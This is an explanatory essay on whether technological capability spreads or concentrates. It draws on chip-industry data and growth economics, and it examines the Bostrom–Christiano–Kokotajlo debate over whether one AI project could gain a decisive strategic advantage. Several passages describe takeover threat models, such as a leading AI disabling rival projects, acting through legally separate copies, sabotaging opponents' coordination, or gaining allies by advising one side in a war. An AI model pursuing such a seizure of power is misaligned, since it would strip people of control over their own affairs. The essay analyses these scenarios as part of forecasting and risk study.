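# Does technological capability spread out or concentrate in a few leaders?

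## What it means for capability to spread or concentrate

Technological capability is what an actor can do with the techniques it can use, such as the chips a company can make, the electricity a country can generate per inhabitant, or the problems an AI developer's software can solve. As technology advances, flattening occurs when capability becomes more evenly distributed across actors, and spiking occurs when a few actors come to hold a larger share of it.

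Economists have studied both the spread and the concentration of capability for decades, mostly under other names. Some study how machines and methods spread between countries. Others ask why certain firms get much more out of the same labour and equipment than their competitors do, and OECD economists have reported a growing gap between the most productive firms and the rest. The frontier is the best capability anyone has reached at a given time, and a follower is anyone behind it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology, or of know-how, from those who have it to others. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether capability is spreading, because they measure different things.

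### Why the question came to matter for AI

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether a single AI project might get far enough ahead of the others to "dictate the future". This question made the distance between the leading project and the next one central to the debate about AI risk.

Bostrom calls such a position a decisive strategic advantage. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a guide to his book for an online reading group, gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". The holder might or might not use it to set up what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major coordination problems.

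Whether the advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also suggests that domination may be much harder than threatening destruction, because the dominant actor may have to be safe from every existing or future attack. An actor that could destroy its rivals but not survive their retaliation would not dominate them.

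World domination is hard to test for, so *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first essay in a series on how an actor might achieve it, proposes a narrower definition. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it has the unilateral ability, and plausibly the political will, to stop all others from developing stronger technology than it has while continuing to develop its own. Because the definition requires political will, a plague that spared only a chosen few might count as a decisive advantage for a terrorist group but not for a democracy, which would never release it. The definition also covers cases without a war, such as an enforceable treaty that put one joint project in charge of advanced AI and punished countries that defected.

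Both definitions depend on how one actor compares with the others, which the quality of the best AI does not settle. KatjaGrace imagines an AI program whose copies, added together, far outperform the rest of humanity. If many parties control those copies, no party has a decisive advantage, and she considers this the usual outcome for new technologies. A company might sell versions of its AI to a range of organisations, each with its own goals. The AI would then do much of the world's work without putting its maker in control.

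### Inventing, producing and using

Her example depends on separating the people who create a technology from the people who end up with it. A finer division separates those who invent a technology, those who own or run the means of producing it at the frontier, and those who use it. Invention, frontier production, and use can each be evenly or unevenly distributed, and one can spread out while another becomes more concentrated.

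In the 1970s and 1980s, for example, the dominant computer chip companies designed, made, tested and sold their own chips. In 1987 the Taiwanese government established the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, or factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. This let firms design chips without owning a plant. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) reports that such "fabless" firms now make up roughly 90% of all semiconductor firms and earn a third of the industry's revenue.

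Production at the frontier, by contrast, became more concentrated. The Chip Insider's *Consolidation in the Semiconductor Industry* (2013) already described the number of leading-edge suppliers as steadily shrinking. Hunt's *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) reports that by 2021 only TSMC and the South Korean company Samsung had commercially viable capacity at 5 nanometres, then the most advanced generation of logic chips. It puts about 85% of that capacity in Taiwan and 15% in South Korea. (Its more detailed table of wafer capacity at 4–5 nanometres gives Taiwan nearer two-thirds, but still gives the two places 98% together.) Hunt estimated that a single leading-edge factory cost $20 billion in 2021 and would cost $32 billion for the generation due in 2025. The two trends are connected because foundries spared designers that expense, and could bear it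 themselves only by pooling the orders of many designers.

The use of leading-edge chips followed a third pattern. The United States had no 5-nanometre manufacturing capacity in 2021, yet Hunt estimated that it accounted for about a quarter of world demand for leading-edge chips. A country can evidently make heavy use of a frontier technology that it cannot produce. Its position is less secure than a producer's, though, and Hunt worried mainly that a war over Taiwan would cut off the supply.

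The number of firms shows that entry into chip design became easier, but it doesn't show that design capability became evenly spread. Nine-tenths of the firms earn one-third of the money, and a few firms may do most of the important designing. Foundries also invent, since each new generation of chips requires new manufacturing processes. Even with these limits, the chip industry appears to be opening up if one looks only at the number of design firms, and closing if one looks only at the leading-edge factories.

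### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the combined share held by the top *n* actors. If five firms have 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5% of a market, the top two have 70%.

The Herfindahl index, which competition authorities usually call the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, takes every firm into account by adding up the squares of their percentage shares. Squaring gives large firms disproportionate weight. For the five firms, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 2,850. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero.

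The Gini coefficient measures inequality among a given set of actors. For a set of firms, it is the sum of the differences between every pair, divided by the number of firms times their combined total. The differences among the five firms add up to 180, so their coefficient is 180 / (5 × 100) = 0.36. A coefficient of zero means that every actor has the same amount, and it approaches 1 as a single actor in a large group comes to hold everything.

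These measures can disagree sharply, even in very small markets:

| Market | Top two | Herfindahl index | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five firms with 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5% | 70% | 2,850 | 0.36 |
| The same five, plus five firms with no sales yet | 70% | 2,850 | 0.68 |
| Two firms with 50% each | 100% | 5,000 | 0 |

Adding five newcomers with no sales to a market can almost double its Gini coefficient without changing its Herfindahl index. A market split evenly between two giants is perfectly equal by the Gini coefficient but highly concentrated by the Herfindahl index. Which measure matters depends on the concern. When companies were withdrawing from leading-edge chipmaking, Communications of the ACM quoted one observer, Gargini, who thought two suppliers sufficient and three "great". A customer facing a duopoly might be more concerned. Someone worried about a decisive strategic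 advantage should find two equal leaders fairly reassuring, at least about whether one can dominate the other.

The share of the top 1% has the same weakness as the Gini coefficient. Suppose that 1,000 firms hold 1,000 patents between them and the ten largest holders, who make up the top 1%, have 300, or 30%. If 1,000 new firms with no patents appear, the top 1% becomes twenty firms. If the next ten largest holders have 100 patents between them, the share of the top 1% rises to 40%, although no firm has gained or lost a patent. The share of the top ten stays at 30%.

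The American Economic Liberties Project (2024), an advocacy group that blames the chip industry's consolidation on business practices rather than economies of scale, puts the Herfindahl index of the world's foundries at 3,621, with TSMC taking 58% of revenue. The square of 58 is 3,364, so TSMC alone accounts for 93% of the index. An OECD overview of chipmaking capacity of every kind finds that five economies hold nearly 90% of the world total, while the ten largest manufacturers hold only around half. The same factories therefore look far more concentrated when counted by country than by company. Capacity is more concentrated still at the frontier, where two companies were left in 2021.

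### Lag and gap

Shares describe how a total is divided. The AI debate is more often about the distance between a leader and a follower, which can be expressed in two ways.

A lag is how much later a follower reaches a level that the leader has already reached. In *World Technology Usage Lags*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) measured lags for ten technologies, with the United States as the leader. For each country, they calculated how many years earlier the United States last had the same usage per person. Uruguay's electricity production per person in 1990 matched the American level of 1949, so its lag was 41 years. Spain in 2002 had about as many personal computers per person as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years. Where the American figures skip years, they estimated the missing values by drawing a straight line between the two nearest observations.

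Lags do not depend on units, so one can compare tractors with telephones, and they require a long historical record only for the leader. But they work only if the leader is actually ahead. Many countries have a mobile phone lag of zero in the 2002 data because the United States was itself behind on mobile phones.

A gap is the distance between two levels at one moment, and it can be measured as a ratio or as a difference. If the leader is at 200 and the follower at 100, the ratio is 2 and the difference is 100. If they are at 400 and 240 some years later, the ratio has fallen to 1.67 but the difference has grown to 160, so the follower is closer to the leader by the first measure and further behind by the second.

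Measuring a gap as either a ratio or a time lag requires a scale on which both actors can be placed, and such a scale is not always available. Chipmakers label their generations in nanometres, but Wong and Plummer (2023) warn that labels from different companies are not directly comparable. Intel's 10-nanometre chips were roughly equivalent to TSMC's or Samsung's 7-nanometre chips. A ratio also cannot describe the gap when the follower has nothing, as when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them for some years after 1945. That gap can still be expressed as a lag, which was quite short.

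The speed of progress determines how large a gap a given lag produces. If the leader's capability grows at a steady rate *g* per year and the follower reaches each level *L* years later, the leader's capability is (1 + *g*)^*L* times the follower's.

- With growth of 10% a year and a lag of 5 years, the ratio is 1.1^5, or 1.61.
- With growth of 100% a year and a lag of 1 year, the ratio is 2^1, or 2.

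The lag has fallen by four-fifths, but the follower is further behind in level than before. To keep the ratio at 1.61 while the leader doubles its capability every year, the follower would have to cut its lag to about eight months. Whether followers are "catching up" therefore depends on the measure. Even when growth and lag are constant, the absolute difference keeps widening. Suppose the leader is at 161 and the follower at 100, with 10% annual growth and a lag of 5 years. Ten years later, the leader is at 418 and the follower at 259. The ratio is still 1.61, but the difference has grown from 61 to about 158.

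Something similar has happened to national incomes. Comin and colleagues also computed lags in GDP per person for 138 countries and found that between 1950 and 2000 the countries furthest behind the United States tended to cut their lags the most. South Korea's lag fell from 183 years to 34, and Ireland's from 56 to 13. But the tendency was loose. The initial lag explained only 12% of the variation between countries, and Argentina's lag grew from 16 years to 59. Standard studies of income levels, moreover, found no general tendency for poor countries to grow faster than rich ones over the period.

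The two findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. The usual studies compare a poor country's growth with a rich country's growth in the same years. A lag compares it with American growth when America was equally poor, which may have been slower. Suppose the United States grew 1% a year when it was at the follower's income level and grows 2% a year now. A follower growing at 2% achieves in one year about as much growth as America once did in two. Its lag therefore shrinks by about a year annually, while its income remains the same fraction of American income. Two measures of technology adoption also moved in different directions. Comin and Mestieri (2018) found that over two centuries, poor and rich countries converged in how long they took to adopt new technologies but diverged in how intensively they used them.

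Leads in AI are also usually stated in years, and have to be converted into gaps in capability. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive militarily as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in the Gulf War. If capability grows 2% a year, a three-year lead is a gap of about 6%, too small to matter militarily. If capability doubles every year, the same lead is a factor of eight. How much military power that would give is a separate question, and the Gulf War suggests that military advantage need not be proportional to the gap in technology. Aschenbrenner describes the coalition's technology as better sensors, munitions and aircraft rather than anything "godlike", but the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000.

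## The case that capability spreads

People who expect AI to spread like earlier technologies often cite Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, according to Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), which argues against them. In a short guest text for KatjaGrace's reading group on *Superintelligence* in 2014, Christiano wrote that new technologies usually spread throughout the world, although a single country or coalition may keep one to itself in wartime. New technologies do not normally let a small group dominate everyone else, so anyone who expects AI to give one project a decisive strategic advantage has to explain why AI is unusual.

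### A small leader against everyone else

A small group with better technology still has few people and little money, so Christiano expects it to make further progress more slowly than the rest of the world combined. Suppose a group employs 1% of the researchers in a field, and its technology makes each of them five times as productive as a researcher elsewhere. For every 5 discoveries the group makes, the rest of the world makes 99. The group's researchers would have to be 99 times as productive as those elsewhere to match the rest of the world.

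The group also has a reason to let others use its technology. A technology is more useful the more widely people deploy it, so its inventor usually gains more by selling or leasing it than by using it alone. KatjaGrace gives the example of a lone inventor of writing, who might reasonably have expected it to greatly speed up his own progress but probably should not have hoarded it to seize power alone. She doubts that AI developers will find it hard to decide whether to sell or hoard, because she expects one option to be obviously better in the circumstances, though it is uncertain which.

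In a war, selling may strengthen the enemy, but allies still gain by sharing with each other. Christiano expects coalitions to keep growing until at most a handful of factions remain. That would still be a very concentrated world, so his argument rules out a single dominant actor but doesn't imply anything close to equality.

Christiano's argument, which compares one group with "the rest of the world", also holds only if the others learn from each other. If 99 rivals each make one discovery and keep it secret, the group with five discoveries is well ahead of each of them.

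### The 10,000-fold estimate

Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. The team would have to do work that would cost anyone else $10 trillion. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's post, he added that even this would be only a modest fraction of world output, and that a team with a 1,000-fold increase would still be smaller than the world's militaries. A 10,000-fold increase therefore looks like the minimum the team would need.

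The 10,000-fold estimate is also about small teams. A company that spent $100 billion would need only a 100-fold increase to reach the same $10 trillion, so the estimate is less reassuring if the leading project is already large.

A commenter called diegocaleiro thought the requirement was too strong for a different reason. A project might not need to outproduce the world if it controlled a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. It could also steal wealth, and if it did so faster than the world economy grew, it could eventually hold most of the world's wealth.

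Christiano replied that theft gives a project an advantage only if the project is better at stealing than the rest of the world. He thought AI was better suited to production than to war, which requires large investments in personnel and equipment. He therefore thought others were much more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to plunder the world without serious repercussions. He conceded that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the unprepared world of 2014, but he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible. This part of his reply is a forecast of how governments will behave, and the economics of diffusion gives it little support.

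The commenter answered that an AI could act through copies of itself that the law treated as separate entities, so nobody could hold it responsible for their actions. It could also mix theft with legitimate business, as the Italian mafia did, and sabotage its opponents' ability to coordinate. Such sabotage would be a serious problem for Christiano's argument, which relies on the rest of the world forming large coalitions.

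The exception Christiano took most seriously was an abrupt change in which resources matter. If the capacity to do AI research suddenly became most of what counted in the economy, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. A change that was slow or that everyone expected would not have this effect. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* later reported that he still gave a fast takeoff, in which AI capability rises very quickly, about a one-in-three chance. Much of his disagreement with his critics is therefore about how likely a sudden jump is. The economist Robin Hanson thinks a sudden jump is unlikely because most innovations are small.

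KatjaGrace gives another reason to expect the leader's rivals to be close behind. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point after which an AI system improves mainly through its own work. KatjaGrace points out that before crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast.

### Why followers can grow faster

Economists who study the growth of countries have a separate reason to expect gaps to narrow. Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, states the hypothesis that over any long period, countries that start with lower productivity tend to raise it faster. A follower can adopt methods the leader already uses, while the leader has to wait for new ones.

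Abramovitz explains the effect through the age of machinery. When a leader replaces an old machine, it gains the progress made since it bought that machine. A follower's old machine was already out of date when it was new, so the follower gains more by replacing it. Suppose the best available technology improves by 2% a year and both countries replace their machines after 20 years. The leader's new machine is 1.02^20, or 1.49, times as productive as the old one. If the follower's old machine was 15 years out of date when bought, its replacement is 1.02^35, or 2.0, times as productive. The follower can make this larger gain only once, because its next replacement will bring the same 49% as the leader's, so catching up slows as the gap closes.

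Followers can copy ways of organising a business as well as machines, and they can often move underused workers out of farming and petty trade. Modernisation also attracts investment, which gives each worker more equipment.

*Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1995) presents a model in which discoveries in the leading economies drive long-run growth everywhere, and followers converge towards the leaders because copying is cheaper than innovation over some range. But copying costs tend to rise, which slows the followers down. In the model, leaders also have too little incentive to invent and followers too much incentive to copy when intellectual property rights are poorly defined.

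A follower that relies only on copying stays behind a leader that keeps advancing. Suppose the leader's level grows at a steady rate *g*, and the follower closes the remaining difference at a rate *c* by copying (both rates compound continuously). The follower's level then settles at *c* / (*c* + *g*) of the leader's.

- If *c* is 10% a year and *g* is 2%, the follower settles at 83% of the leader's level, about 9 years behind.
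- If *c* is 10% a year and *g* is 50%, it settles at 17% of the leader's level, about 3.6 years behind.

In this model, copying keeps the follower from falling further behind indefinitely, but it never closes the gap while the leader keeps advancing. If two followers copy equally well, the one with the faster leader is fewer years behind but has a larger gap in capability.

Abramovitz tested the hypothesis against estimates of output per hour worked in 16 industrialised countries between 1870 and 1979. Among the 15 countries other than the United States, the standard deviation of productivity fell from 50% of the average to 15%. The lower a country's initial productivity ranked, the higher its productivity growth ranked over the whole period, almost without exception (rank correlation −0.97). This convergence was weaker before the Second World War, reversed across the war, and was strongest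 in the 25 years afterwards.

The correlation between a low starting level and fast later growth partly reflects errors in the data. If an estimate for 1870 is too low, the country's later growth will look too fast. The fall in the spread between countries is better evidence, because random errors of equal size at both dates would not make the spread shrink. Abramovitz granted, however, that the later estimates are probably more accurate, which leaves some bias. A bigger limitation is that all 16 countries had successfully industrialised. He thought it unlikely that a wider sample would show the same convergence.

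He expected a country to catch up quickly only if it was "technologically backward but socially advanced". A socially advanced country had, among other things, an educated population, experience of running large enterprises, and financial institutions able to fund them. He called these characteristics social capability and admitted that nobody knew quite what the term meant or how to measure it. This makes it harder to use the theory to test whether capability spreads, since one can attribute almost any failure to catch up to a lack of social capability. *Technological Diffusion, Conditional Convergence, and Economic Growth*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, also reports strong evidence of diffusion but not full convergence. Differences in productivity persist even in the long run because of geography and institutions.

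### How know-how reaches followers

The theory assumes that followers can get hold of what the leaders know. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked respondents from 130 lines of business in American manufacturing how well various methods worked for learning about a competitor's new technology. The scale ran from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective), and the average answers were:

| Method of learning | New processes | New products |
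|---|---|---|
| Independent research and development (R&D) | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Licensing the technology | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Reverse engineering the product | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Publications or technical meetings | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Hiring R&D staff from the innovating firm | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Reading patents | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Talking to the innovating firm's employees | 3.6 | 3.6 |

A follower can buy a product and use the technology without being able to make it, as the United States did with leading-edge chips. A licence allows the follower to produce the technology itself, but the owner has to agree and may refuse to license a dangerous rival.

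**Imitation.** Respondents to a survey by Levin and colleagues rated their own research as the best way to learn about a rival's technology. Once a competitor has shown that something works, a firm can look for its own way of doing it. Patents are a weak obstacle in most industries. Respondents said the most important limit on patents was that competitors could legally "invent around" them. One respondent also said that studying a competitor's work could help a firm's research in areas where it was not imitating anyone.

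A competitor can reverse engineer a product by buying it and taking it apart to work out how its maker designed it. This works less well for manufacturing processes, which the innovator can keep inside its factory. Guided missiles and several kinds of industrial machinery were very expensive to duplicate even where patents gave little protection, presumably because they were so complex.

**Publication.** Scientific papers, conferences and patents make some knowledge available to everyone. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how fast this knowledge spreads through the American economy. Between firms, the most common lag averaged 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Publication can also help a project that keeps its own work secret. Bostrom argued that if open resources contained most of the insights needed for superintelligence, a small team might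 be able to combine them.

Capability spreads when researchers change employers, because they take skills and knowledge that the old employer may never have written down. How much this matters varies widely by industry. In the 43 lines of business that relied most on personal contact to learn about new processes, hiring a rival's researchers scored 5.1, compared with 3.7 in the largest group, which had 68. Know-how can also be stolen. One participant in KatjaGrace's discussion observed that a country leaving a shared nuclear project would need its own reactors and fissile material, while one leaving a shared AI project might need only some stolen thumb drives.

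Companies that pool knowledge narrow the gaps between them, though they can leave outsiders further behind. Semiconductor firms licensed their patents to each other because each new chip built on inventions that many companies owned. Established firms rarely licensed a newcomer until it had a significant position in the market, so prudent newcomers built up their own patents to bargain with. According to Kokotajlo, people who think capability spreads also expect followers to form coalitions against the frontrunner, which can offset a lead that no follower could match alone.

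These channels take time and money. In a 1985 article based on data from 100 American firms, Edwin Mansfield found that rivals generally learned the detailed nature and operation of a new product or process within about a year. Duplication takes longer, and Levin and colleagues found that the typical industry needed one to three years to duplicate a major innovation. In 76 of the 127 lines of business with responses on cost, copying a major unpatented product cost at most three-quarters of what the innovator had spent on R&D. Patents made very expensive or impossible copying much more common. For a major patented product, copying cost more than the innovator's R&D, or timely duplication was considered impossible, in 42 of the 127 lines.

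Most respondents also thought that only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation. The survey covered manufacturers in the 1980s, so it may be a poor guide to software. Still, it suggests that diffusion often means a few capable competitors catch up, while most firms never could. A few competitors may be enough to prevent any one of them from dominating, which is what Christiano's argument requires.

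### What the view predicts

If capability tends to spread, followers should reach the leader's present level within a short time, gaps should shrink, and leaders should usually sell or lease what they have, because that is how they profit from it. Bostrom's own historical examples fit the first prediction, since KatjaGrace summarises them as leads of a few months to a few years.

Flattening should also make changes of leader common. When several competitors are close behind, any of them can take the lead with one good innovation. Abramovitz stresses that the simple theory of catch-up predicts only that differences will shrink, not that the leader will change. Yet ranks changed often in his data. Britain lost the lead to the United States towards the end of the nineteenth century and fell ten places among the 16 countries between 1870 and 1979, while France rose eight. His explanation is that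 catching up may itself improve a country's social capability, which could carry it past the leader.

The case that capability spreads would be weaker if one leader stayed ahead through successive generations of a technology while followers took longer to match each one. It would also be weaker if a leader profited more from keeping its best technology to itself than from selling it, or if a small group progressed faster than everyone else combined. Short lags alone would not settle the question, because a leader could be only a short time ahead and still be far more capable.

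The long American lead is a difficult case for the flattening view. The other 15 countries converged on each other between 1870 and 1979, but on average they made no net gain on the United States. The gap appears to have widened until 1929, and the Second World War widened it further before the followers began to close it. Abramovitz attributes this partly to the world wars and to the followers' inexperience with large-scale production. He also points out that the most rewarding technologies of the period favoured countries with large markets and abundant natural resources, such as the United States. A smaller country could therefore know how American factories worked and still be unable to run similar ones as profitably.

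## The case that capability concentrates

People who expect capability to concentrate can accept that know-how usually spreads, but they argue that it may spread too slowly to matter. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom compares the usual lag between rival projects with how long AI might take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a transition he calls the takeoff.

### A short lag in a fast takeoff

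Bostrom estimates that the leading project in a strategically important technology is typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If the takeoff lasts for decades, a project one year behind will go through most of it at the same time as the leader, and neither will get far ahead. If it lasts for days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else begins. If its length is moderate, either outcome is possible.

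Two projects can also end up far apart in capability even if their takeoffs overlap. Bostrom imagines an AI that takes nine months to get from human level to crossover, the point after which it improves mainly through its own work, and three more months to reach superintelligence. The leading project starts six months before its rival. It reaches superintelligence in month 12, while the rival reaches crossover in month 15 and superintelligence in month 18. The lag stays at six months, but the gap in capability becomes enormous once the leader's AI speeds up its own improvement. Bostrom thinks the leader could use those six months to disable competing projects and make its lead permanent.

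The example assumes that the rival cannot copy or steal the leader's AI during those months. Bostrom accepts that imitation normally narrows a leader's advantage, and that a government might tax the leader, break it up or seize it. But he expects imitation to become harder once a follower is too far behind, as a racing cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders ahead. The follower may not understand the leader's discoveries, or may lack the systems they run on. Abramovitz expected the countries furthest behind to gain the most from copying, but only if they had the social capability, so both may be right about followers at different distances.

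Bostrom also thinks an AI project might leak fewer secrets than an ordinary company. Employees have their own interests, and some sell information or leave for a competitor. The parts of an AI system might all share the same goals, so a rival would have nobody to bribe or hire away. The project would have this advantage only once AI had replaced most of its people, and a rival could still steal the software.

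A leader that expects to lose its advantage has a reason to use it quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons in this respect. A country that has the bomb, and knows its rival will have it next year, can attack now or give up its advantage. John von Neumann wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union while it still had a monopoly. The United States didn't, so the incentive alone isn't enough to cause an attack. Bostrom points out that conquest would have done almost unthinkable harm even during the monopoly, and that a country able to disarm all the others without killing anyone would find a first strike much more tempting.

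### A decisive lead without a sudden jump

Bostrom's argument is strongest if the takeoff is fast, which Christiano and others consider unlikely. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in a 2019 post that one project could gain a decisive lead even if progress were gradual. He assumed for the sake of argument that Christiano was right to expect something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Even then, he put the chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more. He left open whether the project would use it.

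Kokotajlo starts by comparing military strength across 30 years. He borrows the Elo rating system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guesses that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have taken over the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860 because of iron-hulled steamships. In a dogfight between aircraft built 30 years apart, he expects the newer ones to be limited only by their ammunition.

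Kokotajlo then calculates how long those 30 years of progress would take at a faster pace. At 10 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, they would take 3 years, and at 100 times the speed, 0.3 years, or less than four months. A lead of 0.3 to 3 years should therefore be enough for a decisive advantage, and he considers leads of that length fairly common in technology.

The military comparison is the shakiest part of this argument. An army depends on an economy to supply it, and the world of 1910 might not have been able to produce the fuel and munitions that the German army of 1939 needed, so Germany might have won every early battle and then run out of fuel. The comparison also involves a large country that is 30 years ahead in everything. A company equally far ahead in AI software would still depend on other companies for factories, chips and electricity, and these might be no more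 advanced than what its rivals use. Kokotajlo describes his post as an argument by analogy and adds that he is not a historian.

### Keeping secrets when progress is fast

A lead of this kind lasts only if the leader can keep its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo argues that secrets will not leak 10 to 100 times faster just because technology advances that much faster. The same kinds of people will work in the same kinds of institutions, and AI might help those who guard secrets as much as those who steal them. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States.

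If he is right, the same secrecy protects a larger lead. If a discovery takes two years to leak, a leader that is two years of progress ahead at the ordinary pace would be 20 years ahead, measured at that same pace, once progress became 10 times faster.

A project that hoards its technology gives up the income from selling it, but Kokotajlo similarly doubts that the pressure to earn money will rise with the pace of progress. As of 2019, the AI company DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing its parent company roughly a billion dollars a year. He thought a leading project could run for about five years on money from investors, a parent company or a government.

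This assumption is doubtful in an economy that AI is transforming. Investors who waited five years for a return would miss far more growth than they do now, and the project's competitors could spend their revenue on more computers and staff. But a company can sell an AI system's answers without revealing how it built the system, which brings in money and still protects many of its secrets.

England tried to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo replies that secrets leak much more easily from a whole economy than from one AI project, and that England would have had to keep its secrets for more than 30 years.

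Kokotajlo imagines that the leading AI companies stop publishing their research early in the transition but continue to learn from public research. The leader begins one year ahead, and leaks and sales reduce its lead to six months. He equates those six months with a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but by his own figures, which have progress moving 10 to 100 times faster, they are worth 5 to 50 years. The lead would reach his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

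### The hoarding model

Christiano doubted that a small group could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo responds with a simple model in which a group can lead without doing so. Each project can use all public innovations plus its own secret ones. The best-equipped project is therefore the one with the most secret innovations, even if everyone else together makes many more discoveries.

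Suppose the public pool grows by 50 innovations a year, the leader privately makes 10 a year and the runner-up privately makes 9. If they all start from zero, the position after three years is:

| | Public innovations | Private innovations | Total available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| Runner-up | 150 | 27 | 177 |

The leader makes only about one in seven of the 69 innovations produced each year, but it has access to more of them than anyone else. Its lead is less than 2%. The runner-up gains access to 59 innovations a year, so it needs about 19 days to reach the leader's present total. This lag grows by roughly six days a year, and at that rate the lag would take almost 18 years to reach 0.3 years (about 110 days).

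Speeding everything up does not change this. If all the rates are 100 times higher, the leader is 300 innovations ahead after three years, but the runner-up gains 5,900 a year, so it is still 19 days behind. A 19-day lead is about a sixth of what Kokotajlo considers sufficient at this speed.

The model therefore depends on innovations speeding up further innovation, as Kokotajlo recognised. He expected this feedback to make the gap grow much faster, and in absolute terms it does. Suppose both projects now keep all their discoveries secret and make new ones in proportion to the innovations they already have, so that each project's stock doubles every year. After three years, the totals of 180 and 177 have grown to 1,440 and 1,416. The difference has risen from 3 to 24, but the leader is still less than 2% ahead, and the runner-up is still about nine days behind. The leader would pull away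 in relative terms only if its larger stock gave it a faster percentage growth rate than the runner-up's.

### Rivals who work together

Christiano expects coalitions that could share technology among their members and withhold it from the leader. Kokotajlo replies that this will be harder in AI research than in trade, because he thinks AI progress depends much more on a few exceptional people talking face to face than an economy does. He adds that a successful coalition is in effect another project and could itself gain a decisive advantage.

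The claim about exceptional people is open to question. If AI progress depends mainly on computing power, data and electricity, companies can pool these through trade, as they already do. Counting a coalition as a project also makes the conclusion less alarming, since one actor would not be dominating the rest if most of the world shared the advantage. Kokotajlo partly concedes this but thinks a small number of people would control even a broad AI coalition.

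But followers do not always unite against the strongest power. In the discussion KatjaGrace hosted on Bostrom's chapter, JoshuaFox cited Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who each overthrew an American empire of millions with a few hundred Spanish soldiers. Others objected that European diseases had weakened the empires and that many local rebels had joined the Spaniards. Kokotajlo answered that an AI might find local allies too, for instance by advising one side in a war between humans and ending up in charge of the winners. The example is weak evidence that better weapons alone can defeat a whole continent, but it suggests that a leader can exploit existing quarrels before a coalition forms.

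### The mistake Kokotajlo found

Kokotajlo later withdrew a central part of his argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. When everyone innovates faster, the same number of secret ideas gives a shorter lead in time.

If a leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 10 ideas a year, the leader is three years ahead. If the rival starts gaining 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas put the leader only 0.3 years ahead. Kokotajlo's threshold for a decisive advantage at 10 times the old pace is three years, so the leader would need 300 secret ideas. Kokotajlo thinks that if the leader produces only a small part of the general progress, keeping a three-year lead through such a speed-up is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead would have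 been during the twentieth century.

He illustrates the point with two cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens if every project keeps all its ideas secret and advances in proportion to the ideas it has. Making 90% of the leader's new ideas public is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the lag becomes much shorter.

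In the discussion under his review, Kokotajlo said that his post's core claim, that gradual progress *can* produce a decisive advantage, still held after the correction. But he thought the post's main argument now supported nearly the opposite conclusion, because leads shrink automatically when many projects contribute to progress. A leader can overcome this only if other forces lengthen its lead, and he thought those forces would have to be "very strong indeed".

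The leader's share of research makes a large difference. Kokotajlo suggests that a company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. The hoarding model can be run with a share of this size. If the public pool grows by 60 innovations a year while the leader privately makes 30 and the runner-up makes 10, then after three years the leader has 270 and the runner-up has 210. The runner-up is then more than ten months behind, compared with 19 days under the original numbers. By Kokotajlo's conversion, a ten-month lag would be decisive if progress were at least 35 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution.

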